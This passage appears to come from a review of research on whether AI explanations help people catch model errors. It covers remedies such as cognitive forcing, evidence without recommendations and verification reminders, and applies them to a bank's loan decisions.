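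When Theta's answers came with sources, people agreed more with the right answers and less with the wrong ones, although they clicked on the sources only about a quarter of the time. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a reader who followed one could find the mistake. Invented or irrelevant links would not help readers in this way. When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of their benefit.

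Some explanations contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't introduced the contradictions deliberately, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

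### What people prefer and what they understand

Letting users choose the reasoning format they find clearest might not give them the one that helps them most, according to *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026). In the study, 50 people recruited in university classes looked for errors in GPT-5's reasoning, which was shown in six formats. The researchers had inserted some of the errors.

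| Format | Preferred overall | Saw an error in correct reasoning | Located an inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

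The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, produced more than twice as many false alarms as plain steps. But it led in popularity by only 13 people to 11, and the false-alarm rates are consistent with counts of about 5 in 26 and 2 in 26. The difference in locating errors is larger and harder to dismiss. Readers have to match a plan to the steps that follow it, and this extra text may make a mistake harder to find. However, Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so length and wording varied along with structure.

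Ratings of understanding have a similar weakness. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, adding text by GPT-5.6 Sol to seven charts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26. Statistically, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust.

People may have learned to read the charts, or the fluent text may only have made the charts seem clear. The study allows for both explanations, and its analysis can't distinguish them because it compares two ratings from the same person.

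The text also went beyond explaining the charts, because the researchers had asked the model to mention any accuracy improvements from the original studies. One explanation, for a circuit-board heatmap, added that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A reader who learned this could reasonably trust the prediction more without understanding the heatmap any better.

A follow-up study could ask people what the colours mean and which part of the board the inspector should check. It could also give some people a fluent text that misdescribes the chart. If their perceived understanding rose as much as it did with an accurate text, the ratings would be measuring how well the text reads rather than how much people learn from it.

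### When text helps

Text explanations seem most useful when readers can check the steps themselves. An LSAT reader can compare each claim with the passage, and anyone can see that 213 million isn't two-thirds of 430 million. Evidence from quiz teams also suggests this. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced players who guessed an answer, then saw answers and explanations from two AI teammates and could change their minds. The study measured 57 features of the explanations, such as length, quotations and coherence.

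Players tended to choose explanations with quotations and wording close to the question, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. Reliance on evidence in the question was the only feature among the six best predictors of both players' choices and whether the AI was right. This is a correlation, and easier questions may have produced better-grounded explanations. But it suggests that people can use written explanations well when the explanations direct them to something they can look up.

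Being able to check an explanation's facts isn't enough, however, if readers can't check its conclusion. Marusich's participants had each student's details on screen and could easily confirm that the text described them correctly, but they couldn't check whether those details meant that the student would pass. Credit decisions are more like this task than like the LSAT. A loan officer can verify that an applicant's debts are 45% of her income, but not that she will repay. The large gain Cohen found on logic questions is therefore weak evidence that generated text would help a loan officer.

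A checkable argument can also be unfaithful to how the decision was made. That matters less to the officer, who wants to know whether the decision is right and can use a sound argument from any source. The applicant, however, wants to know why the bank refused her. If the scoring model refused her mainly because she had just changed jobs, a language model writing her letter from her file could still correctly state that her debts are high and argue convincingly that this makes her a risk. She could check every figure in the letter without learning the real reason.

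## Getting people to check the system instead of agreeing with it

Suppose a bank adds explanations to its model's loan scores, and its loan officers start agreeing with the model more often but don't catch more of its mistakes. Rewording the explanations may not help, because the officers may not be reading them closely. The bank can also change when the model's advice appears, how much work it takes to check that advice, or whether officers see a recommendation at all.

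### Making people think before they see the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general view of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. Doctors who diagnose by habit pose a similar problem, and some hospitals interrupt the habit with checklists or compulsory pauses, which in medicine is called cognitive forcing.

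In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
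| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the recovery rate, and the three versions did about equally well. But people without AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong, and forcing didn't raise overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals the AI got wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. At those rates, it would reduce overall accuracy with any AI that is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. A bank whose model is right 90% of the time should use forcing only where an uncorrected error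 does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people corrected the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The group averages differ less than this suggests. On a scale from 1 to 5, the forcing designs lowered people's wish to use the system from 3.78 to 3.62 and their trust from 3.91 to 3.72, and either drop could be due to chance. People did clearly find the forcing designs more complex.

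The researchers then split people by need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. They counted an answer as fully correct only if it identified the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but only from 3% to 6% among the others. The researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. However, the share of answers that identified the right ingredient rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% among the others. The reported tests don't compare one group's gain with the other's. People who enjoy effortful thinking also liked the forcing designs less than the others did.

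### Making the check cheaper than the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from a right answer. On this account, cognitive forcing works by making it harder to simply accept the advice. A designer can instead make checking the advice easier than doing the task.

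The researchers tested this with mazes that had four exits, one of them correct. An AI named the correct exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. On small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference. On the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice of exit. Giving the same path as written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because they were tedious to follow. When the highlighting turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

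Overreliance also fell when the bonus for solving a maze correctly rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. If the AI is wrong about a fifth of the mazes, checking one earns a participant at most 0.2 cents on average with the small bonus and 10 cents with the large one. Many experiments on explanations pay so little for accuracy that skipping the check is sensible.

The weakness of this evidence is that anyone who traces a highlighted path knows whether the answer is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as SHAP may not show whether a prediction is correct, and that real explanations are rarely as good as the ones they tested.

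Loan officers can easily check the model's inputs, however. If the screen shows the income the model used next to the figure on the payslip, an officer can spot a mismatch in seconds. This would catch incorrect data, but not a poor forecast made from correct data.

### Showing evidence without a recommendation

Cognitive forcing usually still gives people the machine's answer in the end. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes leaving the answer out. It describes two imaginary friends who give advice. Bluster always says what to do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, though the names may have influenced their choice.

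A doctor who sees an AI's recommendation has to judge the AI as well as the patient, and may fixate on its answer. Miller proposes an alternative, evaluative AI, which lets the doctor choose which possibilities to examine. In a mock-up for skin lesions, the tool narrows seven diagnoses to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool shows that the bleeding and the lesion's location support it, while the itching and asymmetric shape count against it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore.

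Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran a controlled test with 302 people, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The tool gave each fact about a house a weight of evidence for each price bracket:

weight for "low" = log [P(fact | low price) / P(fact | medium or high price)]

If poor construction is three times as common among low-priced houses as among the others, its weight in favour of "low" is the natural log of 3, or about 1.1. A negative weight counts against "low". One group saw the model's prediction and the weights for it, while another saw the weights for all three price brackets but no prediction.

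The model was wrong for half of the 12 houses. In those cases, people who saw its prediction gave the same wrong answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for those who saw only the evidence. The evidence group also disagreed with the model more often when it was right (24.4% compared with 17.8%). Calculated from these averages, d′ is 0.28 for the prediction group and 0.61 for the evidence group, so people who saw only the evidence seem to have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as less likely to agree with the model. Both groups took about 18 minutes.

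This is the most encouraging result for any of these remedies, but nobody in the study worked without AI, so we can't tell how much of it came from the evidence rather than people's own knowledge of houses. The evidence could also mislead people. For one house, all of it favoured "medium" and everyone chose that, but the right answer was "high". A third group saw the weights for the model's answer but not the answer itself. They departed from right answers 41.3% of the time, so hiding the recommendation isn't enough if people can't tell which answer the evidence refers to.

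When a loan has only two possible outcomes, the weight for "will repay" is exactly the negative of the weight for "will default", so showing both gives loan officers no more information than a single list with plus and minus signs. The approach would be more useful if officers were also considering options such as a smaller loan.

A newer test found less benefit. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same with recommendations, with evidence alone and with no AI. But recommendations made people say "yes" on weaker evidence, and people who knew more about the task were just as susceptible. Without recommendations, people showed no clear shift, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 seconds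 with a plain recommendation.

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because a lower standard of evidence in a criminal investigation could mean more false accusations. It is less obvious that the shift did harm here, because unaided people were very reluctant to say "yes". Their response bias was about 1.16, where 0 is neutral, and recommendations moved it towards neutral by 0.19 to 0.34. The shift would be a bias only if people's original caution was right for the task.

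Withholding the AI's recommendation seems less useful when time is short. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 emergency clinicians 12 simulated trauma cases and limited time to decide on blood transfusions and brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions with an AI summary plus a recommendation than with no AI, while the summary alone brought no clear improvement. The two kinds of AI support didn't differ clearly, which is unsurprising with 35 people. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already made up their minds, so it may have worked much like asking them for their own answer before showing the AI's.

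### Warnings, highlights and hints

Bo and colleagues compared ordinary advice from language models with three remedies: a fixed reminder to verify the information, highlighting of uncertain words, and reasoning that left out the answer so that people had to work it out. The table shows what people did when advice on the LSAT questions differed from their first answer. The last column is calculated from the other two.

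| | Took right advice | Resisted wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |

All three reduced overreliance, but none clearly improved accuracy. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of right advice taken to wrong advice taken, from 1.17 to 1.62. That result is fragile because it was one of 12 comparisons of the ratio, with a p-value of .04, and the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. The reminder is also the same for every answer, so it probably can't show people which answers are wrong, although it might prompt them to check. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing such a message, as hospital staff stop noticing alarms that are usually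 false.

In the jar task, leaving the answer implicit reduced the share of people who moved towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%, probably because many didn't want to do the final sum. People also spent much longer on this form of advice. More effort didn't reliably improve judgement. On the LSAT, the reminder took the least extra time and had the best result.

### Telling people about limits in advance

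A developer could instead describe the system's weaknesses before anyone uses it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK, who rated an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Beforehand, some saw how rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction. Others saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples.

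Learning about the limits had a small and inconsistent effect on people's ratings of individual predictions. It had no effect on their general trust in the system once the analysis controlled for differences such as how trusting people were to begin with. Trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

The researchers conclude that the cases people see matter much more than the introductions they read beforehand. They measured how far people's trust in individual predictions was from the AI's actual performance. The set of cases people saw, out of five, accounted for about 31% of the variation in that distance, and the introductions added about 3%. But the AI performed better on some sets than on others, so the distance would vary between sets even if everyone gave the same rating. The difference between the two effects is much smaller for the trust ratings themselves, where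 the sets accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introductions for a further 5.4%.

The study measured trust, not reliance, so it can't show whether the warning would have stopped anyone from following a bad prediction. The warning also gave people no way to tell which of the 15 predictions to doubt.

In arguing for pairing explanations, Xuan and colleagues raise another drawback of listing limits. An explanation leaves out so much that a full list would overwhelm readers. They instead suggest adding only the information that corrects the most likely misreading. For example, if an attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to someone's predicted heart risk, the person may think that lowering cholesterol is the only remedy. A counterfactual might correct this by showing that slightly lower blood pressure and a little more exercise would also be enough.

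The second explanation in a pair should add something new, perhaps at a different level of detail, without repeating the first or losing its connection to it. By this standard, a rule and a counterfactual overlap too much, while a counterfactual and a global ranking of inputs have too little in common. Xuan and colleagues offer formulas for overlap and new information, but these depend on a measure of an explanation's "richness" that they define only loosely. They plan to test whether pairs of explanations prevent more misunderstandings than caveats do.

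### Will people put up with it?

The main objection to most of these remedies is that people dislike extra work and will find ways to avoid it. An officer with 40 files a day would spend 20 minutes on 30-second waits, and would soon start checking email during them. Bo and colleagues' participants rated the advice less helpful under every remedy, even the one-sentence reminder. Miller concedes that people may ignore evidence for and against an option just as they ignore explanations, and that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce mental effort.

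Buçinca and colleagues reply that a system could reserve forcing for the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. If the bank applied the wait only to the eight files with the least certain scores, the waits would total four minutes a day. This is a sensible compromise when most errors occur among uncertain predictions, as they did in Bansal's review tasks. However, officers may come to assume that files without a delay are safe, and be less likely to catch mistakes the system makes with high confidence. Also delaying a few randomly chosen files, and any where an error would be especially serious, would give officers less reason to assume this.

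Nobody knows how long any of the benefits last. Bo and colleagues' experiment typically took less than 10 minutes, Buçinca and colleagues' about 15, and Benk and Miller's 35. None of them tested people again a week later, let alone after months of daily use. A bank that adopts a remedy should therefore keep testing it, for example by mixing in old applications that the model is known to have gotten wrong.

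### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on why the explanation failed, which a small test can usually reveal.

1. **Check whether people use the explanation.** If they decide just as they would with the prediction alone and can't recall what they read, they are probably ignoring it. Make it quicker to check, for instance by putting each figure next to its source. If that fails, ask for an answer before showing the advice, but only on uncertain or costly cases.
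2. **Check whether they understood it.** Ask what the system would do in new cases, and include questions that the explanation can't answer. If people misread it, reword it or add the missing piece, such as a counterfactual beside an attribution. A delay would only give them longer to study something misleading.
3. **Check whether it convinces them regardless of correctness.** If they understand it but accept more right and wrong answers alike, try showing evidence for and against each option without a recommendation. Language models can write such arguments, but someone has to check them. Information about where the model tends to fail may also help. If nothing available separates its right answers from its wrong ones, remove the explanation.
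4. **Test the new version against prediction-only support.** Report agreement when the AI is right separately from the recovery rate, and use the model's real error rate to work out whether the trade is worth making. Repeat the test after a few months of normal use.
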